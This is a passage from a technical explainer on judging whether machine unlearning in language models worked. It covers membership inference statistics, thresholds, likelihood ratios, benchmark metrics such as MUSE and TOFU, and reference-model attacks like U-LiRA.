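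EZ-MIA is thus a good choice for auditing a model that a developer has fully fine-tuned on a small set of texts. Many unlearning experiments, including those on TOFU, use such models. In the TOFU experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on the invented biographies and then try to remove them. High power in those experiments does not show that EZ-MIA could detect an article that appeared once among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model.

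### Testing the attack before unlearning

An auditor needs to check that the attack can detect texts that a model is known to have trained on, just as a medical laboratory checks that a virus test gives a positive result on a sample known to contain the virus. The developer knows that the original model trained on the forget set, so the auditor can first run the attack on that model, using the forget set and matched texts that the model never trained on, and record how many texts in the forget set the attack detects.

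Suppose the forget set has 100 texts and the attack has an FPR of 1%. A drop from 4 flagged texts before unlearning to 1 afterwards could easily be chance, whereas a drop from 79 to 1 would clearly show that unlearning changed what the attack detects. An attack that cannot detect the forget set before unlearning would also fail if the developer had done nothing, so its failure afterwards is no evidence of forgetting. An auditor with such a weak attack should look for a closer reference model, set thresholds for each kind of text, or test the collection as a whole. If none of these works, the auditor should report that the test had too little power to support a conclusion.

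An attack's failure to detect a text does not show that unlearning worked. If the auditor used the strongest attack available, a developer might fairly argue that the text was already private enough and that unlearning was unnecessary.

Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, because an attack can reliably detect the full trace and still miss a smaller one. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the attack detected 79% of papers that had appeared eight times but only 14% of those that had appeared twice. If unlearning removed three quarters of the effect of eight copies, the remaining 0.04 per token would roughly equal the effect of two. The auditor would then miss most of the papers even though a quarter of each paper's trace remained.

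## Setting the threshold and reporting the result

An auditor who has chosen an attack still has to set its threshold. The AUC averages the attack's performance over all thresholds, so it does not show how well the attack works at the chosen one.

### Two attacks with the same AUC

Two hypothetical attacks are each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A scores 100 members above every non-member and ranks everything else at random. Attack B scores 100 non-members below every member and ranks everything else at random. For both attacks, a tenth of the member/non-member pairs are certain to be in the right order and each of the rest has a 50% chance, so the AUC is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

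| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Members flagged at an FPR of 1% | 109 | 11 |
| Members identified with certainty | 100 | 0 |
| Non-members cleared with certainty | 0 | 100 |

Only attack A could support an accusation. Average accuracy does not show this difference. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, one attack is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless.

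The loss attack on their image classifier performed much like attack B. Despite its 60% accuracy, it detected no members at an FPR of 0.1% and did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. But the 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members, as the attack predicted.

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the low rates visible. They argue that an attack violates privacy if it reliably exposes even a few people, and that nobody can act on the results of an attack that flags half of all non-members as members. More than half of the AUC typically comes from thresholds with an FPR of 50% or higher.

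### What a flag and a pass are worth

Palmer wants to know how likely it is that the model trained on her article, given that the attack flagged it. The answer depends on the two error rates and on the prior, which is how likely this was before the test. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

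If the attack flags the text, the likelihood ratio is TPR / FPR. If it doesn't, the ratio is (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). The numerator of the second ratio is the false-negative rate, the share of members that the attack misses.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the attack with the exact counterfactual had a TPR of 3.8% at an FPR of 1%. A flag therefore multiplies the odds by 3.8, which raises a prior of 50% to about 79% but a prior of 1% to only about 4%. A pass multiplies the odds by about 0.97 (0.962/0.99), which lowers a prior of 50% to about 49%. The table adds two stronger results from the same experiment, also at an FPR of 1%.

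| Test | TPR | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a pass | 50% prior after a flag | 1% prior after a flag | 50% prior after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, plain score | 3.8% | 3.8 | 0.97 | 79% | 4% | 49% |
| One copy, standardised score and separate thresholds | 31.4% | 31 | 0.69 | 97% | 24% | 41% |
| Eight copies, plain score | 79% | 79 | 0.21 | 99% | 44% | 18% |

The likelihood ratio for a pass, (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), determines how strongly a passed unlearning test suggests that the model has forgotten the text. The ratio can never be lower than 1 − TPR, so a stricter threshold cannot make up for a weak attack. With a TPR of 3.8%, a pass lowers a 50% prior probability that the model retains the text to no less than 49%, even if the attack never flags a non-member. Lowering it to 5% at an FPR of 1% would require a TPR of about 95%.

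Precision, the share of flagged texts that are members, also depends on the prior, so a published figure may not apply elsewhere. When Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA on a pool in which half the texts were members, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were members, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. If only 1% of the pool had been members, about 2.4% of the texts above the same threshold would have been members.

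Auditors seldom know the prior. The chance that a developer used Palmer's article might be 90% if the developer collected most local newspapers, while the chance for an obscure blog post might be 1%. In an unlearning audit, the prior is the chance that the unlearning method left a trace of the text, which the auditor could estimate by trying the method on other texts. Auditors can report both likelihood ratios and the resulting probability for several priors, so that readers can substitute their own prior.

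The ratios are only as reliable as the error rates used to calculate them. Liu and colleagues found that on CC-News, the ratio for a LiRA flag fell from about 62 to 1 when the training data contained near-duplicates.

### How many non-members a stated rate needs

Suppose an auditor tests n non-members and the attack flags none of them. If the real FPR is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out any p above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because such a p would make this chance less than 5%. To show that the FPR is below 0.1%, the auditor therefore needs about 3,000 non-members with no false positives, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 0.001%.

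If the attack flags 3 of the 3,000 non-members, the estimated FPR is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 0.02% to 0.29%. Smaller tests are much less precise. With 1 false positive among 100 non-members, the interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. Even if the auditor knew that the TPR was exactly 3.8%, the likelihood ratio for a flag could be anywhere from 0.7 to 150, so the flag might not be evidence of membership.

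The forget set has the same problem. If it contains 20 articles and the attack flags none of them, the attack's true flag rate for such articles could still be as high as 14%.

These figures assume that the texts are independent. Ten versions of one agency story provide little more information than a single version. Results can also differ between models. For each model size, Hayes and colleagues repeated their attack on 16 target models that differed only in random seed. At one size, the models had similar AUCs, but the attack failed completely on one of them at low FPRs. An auditor checking a single released model can measure the FPR on that model, but has to test several models to make a claim about a training or unlearning method.

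Liu and colleagues used a bootstrap to account for variation across both passages and models. They repeatedly resampled both at random, with replacement, and took the confidence interval from the spread of the results.

### Setting the threshold on separate texts

*Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) follows a common procedure for auditing unlearned image classifiers. The auditor finds the threshold at which the attack flags 1% of the non-members, then reports what fraction of the forget set it flags. Because the auditor uses those same non-members to choose the threshold, the stated false positive rate is 1% by construction. With 100 non-members, the loosest threshold that flags only one of them would flag about 2% of new non-members on average, but with 10,000 the error is negligible.

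A greater danger is that the auditor tries several attacks on the same texts and reports the best one, which may have scored highest by luck. Measuring error rates on separate data prevents this. Liu and colleagues set thresholds on one group of reference models and measured the error rates on another. When they studied only the most vulnerable examples, they used a third group to select those examples.

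Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, use a ranking that needs no assumption about the shape of the scores. The auditor sets aside n non-members and computes a p-value for the text under test:

p = (1 + number of set-aside non-members that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 set-aside non-members score at least as high as Palmer's article, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. Flagging texts with a p-value of 1% or less keeps the average FPR at or below 1%, provided the non-members are comparable to the text under test. With n non-members, the p-value cannot be less than 1/(n + 1), so 100 non-members cannot support a claim at the 0.1% level.

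### Testing many texts at once

An attack with a false positive rate of 1% has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 texts that the model never trained on. If a newspaper tests its whole archive and publicises the few articles flagged, those articles may therefore be false positives.

A simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of texts. For 1,000 articles and a 5% risk of any false accusation, each article would need a p-value of 0.00005 or less to be flagged, which requires about 20,000 comparison texts. Zhao and colleagues instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged texts that are non-members. The false discovery rate can be very different from the FPR. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles were in the training data and the attack has a TPR of 3.8% and an FPR of 1%. It would flag about 4 members and 99 non-members, so about 96% of the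 flagged articles would be non-members.

Standard methods of controlling this rate assume that the p-values are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways. Zhao and colleagues point out that p-values based on the same comparison texts depend on each other. If those texts happen to have unusually low scores, every p-value will be too small. They present a method for classifiers that adds a correction for this dependence to an existing attack. The method limits false accusations but not missed traces, so an empty list of discoveries would not show that a model had forgotten the archive.

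### One threshold, many error rates

Even an accurate overall FPR may be wrong for a particular text. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an auditor uses one threshold for all texts, the overall FPR is the average of the texts' individual rates. An overall rate of 1% could mean a rate of 0.1% for 90% of the texts and 9.1% for the other 10%. If Palmer's article is in that 10%, a flag is much weaker evidence than the 1% rate implies.

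Standardising each text's score against reference models that did not train on it, as the offline version of LiRA does, gives every text the same FPR at a given threshold if the scores are normally distributed. In experiments on images and tabular data, pooling the raw scores overstated the average TPR. The standardised scores gave nearly the right average with only 64 reference models.

Jälkö and colleagues also found that an attack can look too strong if the reference models' training data all comes from one limited pool. When each model trains on a random half of the pool, the training sets overlap, so the models' outputs vary less than they would with fresh data. If all the variation came from the choice of data, the measured variance would be half the true variance, and a true AUC of 0.60 would appear as 0.64. Hayes and colleagues also used random halves, so their AUCs may be somewhat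 high, though variation from other sources, such as the random seed, would make the error smaller.

Average TPRs can also be misleading, because a forget set is usually a small part of the training data and an average can hide the few examples that remain exposed. Jälkö and colleagues cite an experiment in which the attack detected one example 99.9% of the time at an FPR of 0.1%, although the average TPR was 4%. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues for testing unlearned examples individually for this reason.

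### Thresholds borrowed from other models

An outsider usually has no texts that the developer is known to have left out of training, so they must set the threshold on reference models and hope it suits the developer's model. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on three image datasets and one dataset of purchase records in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. For each set-up, they trained 256 models and attacked each one using the median threshold from the other 255.

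One study first set the threshold on the attacked model's own data, as most earlier studies had done. At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, LiRA's precision was 100%. Each model trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 had only about 25,000 non-members, so this FPR allowed a quarter of a false positive. The threshold was therefore above every non-member's score, which guaranteed 100% precision. A new non-member would exceed a threshold set this way about 0.004% of the time on average.

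The results were worse with borrowed thresholds, especially for models trained in ways that reduce overfitting. The table shows averages for CIFAR-10 at the same nominal FPR.

| Model | Actual FPR | Precision, 50% prior | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training method | 0.002% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| Measures against overfitting | 0.033% | 98% | 91% | 67% |
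| The same measures, starting from a pretrained model | 0.017% | 91% | 71% | 49% |

The actual FPR in the second row averages 33 times the nominal rate, but it varied so much between models that a few bad cases probably account for most of that average. A version of LiRA that uses the same standard deviation for all images kept the FPR at about 0.002% in all three cases. Precision was still low at a looser threshold. With a nominal FPR of 0.1% and a prior of 1%, the standard attack's precision on the pretrained models was only 5%.

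Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the procedure 12 times, changing only the random seeds. In each run, they listed the images that the attack correctly flagged in at least one model. At an FPR of 0.001%, 4,833 images appeared on at least one list, but only 367 (7.6%) appeared on all 12. At an FPR of 0.1%, the share that appeared on all 12 was 15.2%.

Rankings were steadier. When they ranked all the images by how strongly the attack's scores separated models trained on an image from models not trained on it, the average correlation between two runs' rankings was 0.83. The top of the ranking still changed, with two runs sharing on average 330 of their top 500 images and all 12 runs sharing 134. Most of the images that dropped out of the top 500 in a run fell only a little below it. An auditor could therefore use the ranking to choose which texts to examine further, but should not treat one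 run's list as the set of texts that the training method exposes. Jebreel and colleagues note that this instability does not make any particular released model safe.

These experiments used image and tabular classifiers, and the researchers caution that large generative models may behave differently. Precision depends mathematically on the prior for language models too, but the threshold errors may differ in size. In the CC-News experiment, a threshold intended to give an FPR of 5% flagged only 1.2% of the control passages, so a borrowed threshold can also be too strict. Hayes and colleagues call setting the FPR in practice "a challenging and unresolved issue", because it requires cooperation from developers and data owners. If the developer randomly withheld comparable texts from training, the auditor can use those texts to set a threshold on the model under audit instead of borrowing one.

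### When a low false-positive rate is the wrong target

Carlini and colleagues considered an attacker who wants to expose members and loses little by missing some. For an auditor checking for forgetting, a missed trace is worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm may only require the developer to do another round of unlearning, while a missed trace falsely assures Palmer that the model has forgotten the text.

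Reporting only the TPR at a low FPR can therefore make a developer's unlearning look more effective than it is. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, a lower TPR on the forget set counts as better unlearning, but a weaker attack would also lower it. According to *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026), the choice of attack can even change which of two unlearning methods looks better. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) appropriately presents its own results with the caveat that such tests "cannot certify the absence of residual membership leakage".

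Suppose an attack with an FPR of 1% flags 20 texts in a forget set of 1,000. About 10 flags would be expected even if no text had left a trace. If the attack detects 79% of remaining traces, the 10 extra flags suggest that about 13 texts still have one. If it detects only 3.8%, they suggest about 360, though that estimate is very rough. A reader therefore needs the false-negative rate to tell whether unlearning nearly succeeded or failed for about a third of the texts.

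For a forgetting audit, it may be better to fix the false-negative rate and accept the resulting FPR. If an attack has an AUC of 0.767, as in the OLMo 2 experiment, and its scores for members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, it detects about 10% of members at an FPR of 1%. A pass then lowers a 50% prior only to 48%. With a threshold loose enough to detect 95% of members, a pass lowers the prior to about 16%. But the attack then flags 73% of non-members, so most texts that left no trace would also need further investigation.

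Attack B was useless for accusations, but it can clear some texts with certainty, which would be useful here. The loss attack was similarly good at clearing images with very high losses. After unlearning, however, a high loss cannot clear a text, because gradient ascent also produces very high losses.

Sun and colleagues propose estimating what share of the forget set a model has forgotten without classifying each text. They model the forget set's internal representations as a mixture of those of members and non-members, find the proportions that fit best, and resample the data to get a range for the estimate. This avoids counting every text an attack misses as forgotten, but the mixture would fit badly if unlearning had moved the representations far from those of both groups.

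### What a credible report states

- The exact claim, and whether it concerns one text, a near-duplicate family or a collection.
- The attack, the access it needed, the reference models, and every other attack the auditor tried.
- The source and number of the comparison texts, with the blind classifier's results on them.
- How the auditor set the threshold, and on which texts and models. The error rates should come from different ones.
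- The number of members and non-members tested and flagged, with confidence intervals for the TPR and FPR, and the full ROC curve on logarithmic axes.
- The false-negative rate at the same threshold, measured on the original model and, for an unlearning audit, on models that have only partly unlearned similar texts.
- The likelihood ratios for a flag and for a pass, with the resulting probabilities for several priors.
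- The number of texts tested and any correction for testing many at once.
- How much the results change between random seeds, if the claim is about a method rather than one model.
- A verdict of "inconclusive" if the likelihood ratio for the observed result is close to 1 or its confidence interval includes 1.

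## Testing an unlearned model against a retrained one

A model retrained without the forget set shows what an auditor should expect after perfect unlearning. Developers seldom have such a model, but benchmark designers can make one because they add the forget set themselves, late in training and on a small scale. They fine-tune one copy of an existing model on the forget and retain sets to get the original model, and another copy on the retain set alone to get the retrained model.

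### MUSE's privacy-leakage score

For the news part of MUSE, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for five passes over BBC articles that were published after its release. The benchmark's privacy-leakage score is the difference between the unlearned and retrained models' Min-K% AUCs, expressed as a percentage of the retrained model's AUC.

The AUC here is the chance that a random text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a random held-out text, which is the reverse of the usual definition. For the original model, nearly every forget-set article looked more familiar than the held-out texts, so its AUC was close to 0 and its score was −99.8. The retrained model's AUC was 0.47.

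If unlearning raises the AUC from 0 to 0.30, the score is 100 × (0.30 − 0.47)/0.47, or −36. A negative score means that the forget set still looks too familiar, which Lee and colleagues call under-unlearning. If the AUC rises to 0.80, the score is +70, and the forget set looks less familiar than articles the model was not trained on, which is over-unlearning. With a retrained AUC of 0.47, the score can range from −100 to about +113, and scores between −5 and +5 count as good on the benchmark.

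The table gives some of the results on the news articles. The first column shows how much the model's output overlaps with the real continuation of an unlearned article, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column uses the same scale to show how much the model's output overlaps with the correct answers to questions about retained articles.

| Model | Reproduction of unlearned articles | Privacy leakage | Answers about retained articles |
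|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | +5.2 | 0 |
| NPO | 0 | +24.4 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 4.9 | +108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 1.2 | +105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO with a penalty for changing answers on the retain set | 26.9 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

Of the eight methods tested, gradient ascent came closest to zero leakage, but only by destroying the model. When a model assigns very low probability to all text, Min-K% has little basis for distinguishing the forget set from other text, so a score near zero is weak evidence of forgetting unless the model still works.

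Opposite errors can also cancel out in the AUC. If unlearning barely affects half of the forget set and goes too far on the other half, the first half may look more familiar than every held-out text and the second half less familiar than all of them. The AUC would then be 0.5 and the score about +6, although an attacker who flagged both extremes would identify every text in the forget set.

Researchers do not always interpret the score's sign the same way. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses MUSE's formula but takes a positive score to mean under-unlearning. The results table in the MUSE paper also labels one score of +109.6 as under-unlearning, which contradicts the paper's definition. Readers can check whether a paper follows MUSE's convention by looking at the original model's score, which should be strongly negative if it does.

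Small differences between scores may be noise. *GROM* (2026) reports a score of −3.80 on the news articles for its own method, against more than +100 for NPO, and counts −3.80 as close to retraining. The improvement over NPO is far too large to be luck. But if the retrained AUC is 0.47, a score of −3.80 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.45. With 100 texts in each set, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.04, or 9 points on this scale, though some of that error cancels because both models are tested on the same texts. *EvoMU* (2026), which also uses the score, warns that Min-K% results can vary widely from one random sample of texts to the next.

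### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU has 20 questions about each of its 200 invented authors. Its forget-quality measure compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer correct answers to wrong ones. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, express this preference as a truth ratio:

truth ratio = p(correct answer) / [p(correct answer) + p(wrong answer)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and the correct answer is a rewording of the one in the training data. If the two probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, the truth ratio is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. TOFU uses a variant that is highest when the two probabilities are equal.

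The benchmark then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the two models' truth ratios. The test compares the share of questions in each model with a truth ratio below a given value, such as 0.5, and finds the largest gap between the two shares across all values. Forget quality is the test's p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

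A high p-value counts as good unlearning, but it only means that the test did not find a difference. The test is more likely to miss a difference when it uses fewer questions. The table shows the approximate p-value when the largest gap is 0.10.

| Questions | p-value |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | about 10⁻¹⁷ |

So a developer asked to unlearn two authors, with 40 questions in total, would get an almost perfect score. The same gap would fail the usual 5% test if the request covered 20 authors.

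The test also assumes that the two sets of ratios are independent, but both models answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The gap between the two sets is therefore usually smaller than it would be if they were independent, which makes the p-value too high. Because the test compares only the overall distributions, it would also miss errors that offset each other, such as when the unlearned model retains too much about one author and too little about another.

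To certify that the models are alike, the developer would have to state the largest acceptable gap and show that the real gap is smaller. With 400 questions, an observed gap of 0.02 rules out only real gaps above roughly 0.12. Reporting the gap between two retrained models that differ only in random seed would also help, since an unlearned model need not match a retrained model more closely than another retrained model does.

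### What the benchmark scores detect

Dorna and colleagues compared 12 such metrics on TOFU, using a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. They trained 30 models on the information in a forget set of 400 questions, in formats such as biographies and reworded questions. They trained another 30 on similar data without that information. A metric's faithfulness is its AUC in separating the two groups.

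They then took about 400 models unlearned with various methods. For each metric, they kept the models that counted as having forgotten by that metric and had lost no more than 20% of their general performance. They checked whether this result held after two changes: rounding the weights to 4 bits, which developers often do to save memory, and further training on the forget set. A metric loses robustness points if its score rises after rounding, or if the score recovers faster during further training than it does in a model that never saw the forget set.

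| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to further training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| zlib-normalised loss | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, which had the best overall score, measures how little of an answer the model needs in its prompt to complete the rest. Min-K%++ is a later variant of Min-K%.

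The faithfulness column supports the defenders of membership tests. When researchers fine-tune a small model on a set of texts and have well-matched held-out texts for comparison, even the plain loss attack reliably shows whether the model trained on that set. But the 30 models without the information had never seen it, so this column does not show whether an attack can tell a partly unlearned model from a retrained one. The rounding test comes closer to showing this. Rounding adds no information about the forget set, so if a score rises afterwards, the model must have kept something that the attack missed. Dorna and colleagues conclude that auditors should not rely on membership inference alone.

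*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the evaluation with 13 metrics on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Min-K%++ again ranked last. But this time the membership metrics were more robust to rounding than to further training, so which of the two affects them more may depend on the model or the data.

### Overshooting

Suppose models that never trained on Palmer's article give it an average loss of 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the unlearned model gives it a loss of 3.4. The unlearned model passes a one-sided loss attack, but its loss is four standard deviations above the average. If the losses follow a bell curve, only about one retrained model in 16,000 would have a loss that far from the average in either direction.

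The high loss is also evidence that the developer used the article, because a developer has no reason to unlearn a text that the model never trained on. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that attackers could often identify the texts a developer had unlearned. An auditor should therefore flag both abnormally high and abnormally low scores.

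The most thorough forgetting can produce the worst privacy score. Dorna and colleagues scored eight unlearning methods from 0 to 1 on forgetting (how little the model still knew about the forget set) and privacy (how closely its membership scores matched those of a retrained model). A method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97 for forgetting but 0.003 for privacy. The retrained model scored 0.31 for forgetting because it could answer some questions partly right without training on the forget set. SimNPO, a later variant of NPO, scored almost the same for forgetting, 0.32, and had the best privacy score of the eight, 0.63.

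Hayes and colleagues found that developers can easily miss the right moment to stop unlearning and avoid overshooting. When they unlearned random strings from PaLM 2 by fine-tuning on the retain set, their attack was weakest after two passes. By the tenth pass, it was as successful as before unlearning.

They also tried to stop unlearning each string once its probability had fallen to the average for models that had never seen it, and they ended the procedure once more than half the strings had reached that point. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Many strings kept getting less probable after they were left out, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to every random string. Unlearning one newspaper article could similarly push the loss on the rest of the archive too high.

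### Comparing the model before and after unlearning

An outsider may have access to both the original and the unlearned model. Anyone who downloaded the old weights still has them, and a user of an online service may have saved its earlier outputs. Suppose the loss on Palmer's article rises from 2.2 to 2.6 after unlearning, while the loss on another burglary report stays at about 2.6. The two texts now have similar losses, but an outsider who compares the models can still pick out Palmer's article because its loss rose.

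Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, tested this attack on two language models, Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, which they had fine-tuned to predict a commenter's age group or income from a comment. GPT-4 agents had written the comments, so the models' earlier training data could not have included them. The simplest version of the attack needs only a comment's scores from the model before and after unlearning, and it flags the comment if the two scores differ by more than a threshold.

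The attack worked even after exact unlearning, where the model is fully retrained. In a test with 64 comments on Pythia-1.4B, an attacker using the loss could correctly identify about 28 unlearned comments after retraining with only one mistake, compared with 5 to 10 after the four inexact methods. Retraining did not always expose more comments, however. With another score based on the same probabilities, the attacker identified about 22 comments after NPO but only 4 after retraining. A stronger version of the attack, which uses reference models and more detailed outputs, identified over 18% of the unlearned comments at an error rate below 0.1%.

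These results do not show that the retrained model remembers anything. Exact unlearning changes the model because it removes the effect of training on a text. An attacker who can see both models is using that change to test whether the developer deleted the text, not whether the new model still carries a trace of it. A developer who also needs to hide the deletion has to restrict access to the old model or make the change harder to isolate, for example by including other updates in the same release.

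An attacker who has the weights from before and after unlearning can recover some of the text itself. Du and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 comments and unlearned one. They started with random token representations and adjusted them until unlearning the resulting text would have moved the weights in the same direction as the real update. This recovered between 66% and 82% of the words for Pythia-1.4B, depending on the unlearning method and the data, and between 15% and 47% for OPT-1.3B. The attacker has to know which unlearning method the developer used, and a long article unlearned along with many others would be much harder to recover than one short comment. But if a developer publishes both versions of a model, unlearning could help expose Palmer's address.

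### A separate test for each text

Hayes and colleagues use U-LiRA as the tailored attack in their tests. It adapts the likelihood ratio attack to unlearning and uses two groups of reference models. One group was trained on the text and then unlearned it, and the other was never trained on it.

For their image experiment, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per classifier, each containing 200 images from a single category. That produced 10,240 unlearned models for each method. They attacked half of these and used the other half as reference models, which gave them 128 models in each group for every image.

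Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the common attack were both right more than 85% of the time. After unlearning with the two best methods, U-LiRA was still right more than 70% of the time, but the common attack was right less than 60% of the time. The common attack would therefore have seemed effective when tested on the original model, yet it missed much of what remained after unlearning. It did worse despite having an advantage over U-LiRA, because it learned from labelled examples in the model under attack.

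The test on PaLM 2 was much smaller. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the model 20 times on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses, and another 20 times on the same data plus 100 random strings, 100 private facts and 100 false or hostile answers, all invented. They unlearned one kind of item at a time and used ten reference models in each group. U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% on the private facts or the false or hostile answers, but it did on the random strings. The experiment was possible because fine-tuning PaLM 2 on so little data takes much less computation than training it from scratch.

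The number of reference models affects how much the auditor can trust the two curves. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for a curve's true width (its standard deviation), as a multiple of the estimated width.

| Experiment | Models in each group | True width, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA on CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.89 to 1.14 |
| U-LiRA on PaLM 2 | 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| A low-cost U-LiRA test | 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |

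The last row describes the test in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which trained three reference models for each group. With only three, the estimated curve could easily be several times too narrow, which would cause the attack to make many avoidable errors. The paper reported accuracies between 68% and 98% for different methods and took the 68% as a sign of strong resistance. That is still well above chance, and a stronger test might have given a higher figure. By contrast, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which introduced an earlier attack of this type, used 256 original models with 10,000 forget sets for each, or 2.56 million unlearning runs per method.

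The auditor also needs the developer's cooperation because, as *WARP* (2025) explains, U-LiRA's reference models must go through the same unlearning algorithm, with the same settings, as the model under audit. Even a full-strength U-LiRA can miss traces of the text. Hayes and colleagues point out that unlearning can change the distribution of scores so much that a bell curve no longer fits. U-LiRA would then do poorly, even though a different attack might succeed.

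RULI, the per-example test from *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, also models the effect of unlearning explicitly. Sun and colleagues compared it with other audits on retrained image classifiers, for which the correct result is that 100% of the forget set is forgotten. RULI's estimates were 88% on CIFAR-10 with 64 reference models and 73% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, with 32 reference models. A per-example test can therefore report traces where there are none, so an auditor needs to run it on retrained models too.

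Training the reference models takes up almost all of the computing time in these tests. In the same comparison, training one small classifier took 41 minutes, so training 64 would take nearly two days on the same hardware. Running RULI with eight models that were already trained took six seconds. Unlearning was meant to avoid retraining a large language model even once, so a developer can more realistically run the test on a small model, or on one fine-tuned with the disputed texts. The developer could then report the result as evidence about the unlearning method, but not as a measurement of the large model itself.

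### Worst cases, averages and retained texts

Randomly chosen texts may work poorly in an audit, because a model can often predict them well without having trained on them. Du and colleagues therefore modified U-LiRA to use deliberately mislabelled examples, and called the new test U-LiRA+. In a set of film reviews, for instance, one could label "I love this movie so much!" as negative. A model is unlikely to give that label unless it has memorised the example, so training on it is unusually easy to detect.

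They applied U-LiRA+ to the same two language models after unlearning 1% of the data, and report that it detected over 70% of unlearned texts at an error rate below 0.1%. Results varied between settings. In one test of gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, ordinary U-LiRA detected 21% of the texts before unlearning and 1.6% afterwards, which suggested that unlearning had worked, but U-LiRA+ still detected 17% afterwards. Full retraining did erase the mislabelled examples, so the attack was not just detecting that they were unusual. U-LiRA+ requires even more training than U-LiRA because it trains new groups of models for every audited text, whereas U-LiRA can reuse its reference models.

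One objection is that these examples are a worst case by design. Palmer's article is an ordinary news report, and a model could predict most of it from similar reports, so the 70% doesn't estimate the chance that its trace survives. The models also classified short comments rather than generating text. Du and colleagues chose classification because membership inference is harder to define and measure for generated text.

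A guarantee has to cover every text that someone might ask to have deleted. Real training data contains mislabelled examples, as well as rare names, mistakes and unusual addresses that a model can only have learned by memorising them. If a method leaves such examples detectable, its developer cannot promise to remove every text on request. The result refutes a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that the method failed on Palmer's article. The mislabelled examples are also useful as a control, because they show that the attack can detect traces when they exist.

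An average can hide an exposed group of people as well as a few exposed examples. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 texts in a forget set are about people from a majority group and 50 are about people from a minority. If an attack detects 3% of the majority's texts and 43% of the minority's, the overall rate is only 5%. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) planted personal details typical of minority groups and found that, in most cases, these leaked at least 20% more than standard tests on randomly chosen texts would indicate. An auditor should therefore report results separately for rare kinds of text, with enough examples of each to measure a rate.

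Unlearning can make some examples easier to identify as training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Hayes and colleagues found that every method did this to some of the unlearned images. It also happened to more than half of the retained images with the two best methods, and to nearly 70% with another. This is probably because many unlearning methods fine-tune the model on the retain set, which gives it more opportunity to memorise those examples. If Palmer's deletion request leads the developer to train again on other people's articles, those people may lose some privacy. An audit that tests only the forget set would not reveal this.

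### Unlearned texts as a third group

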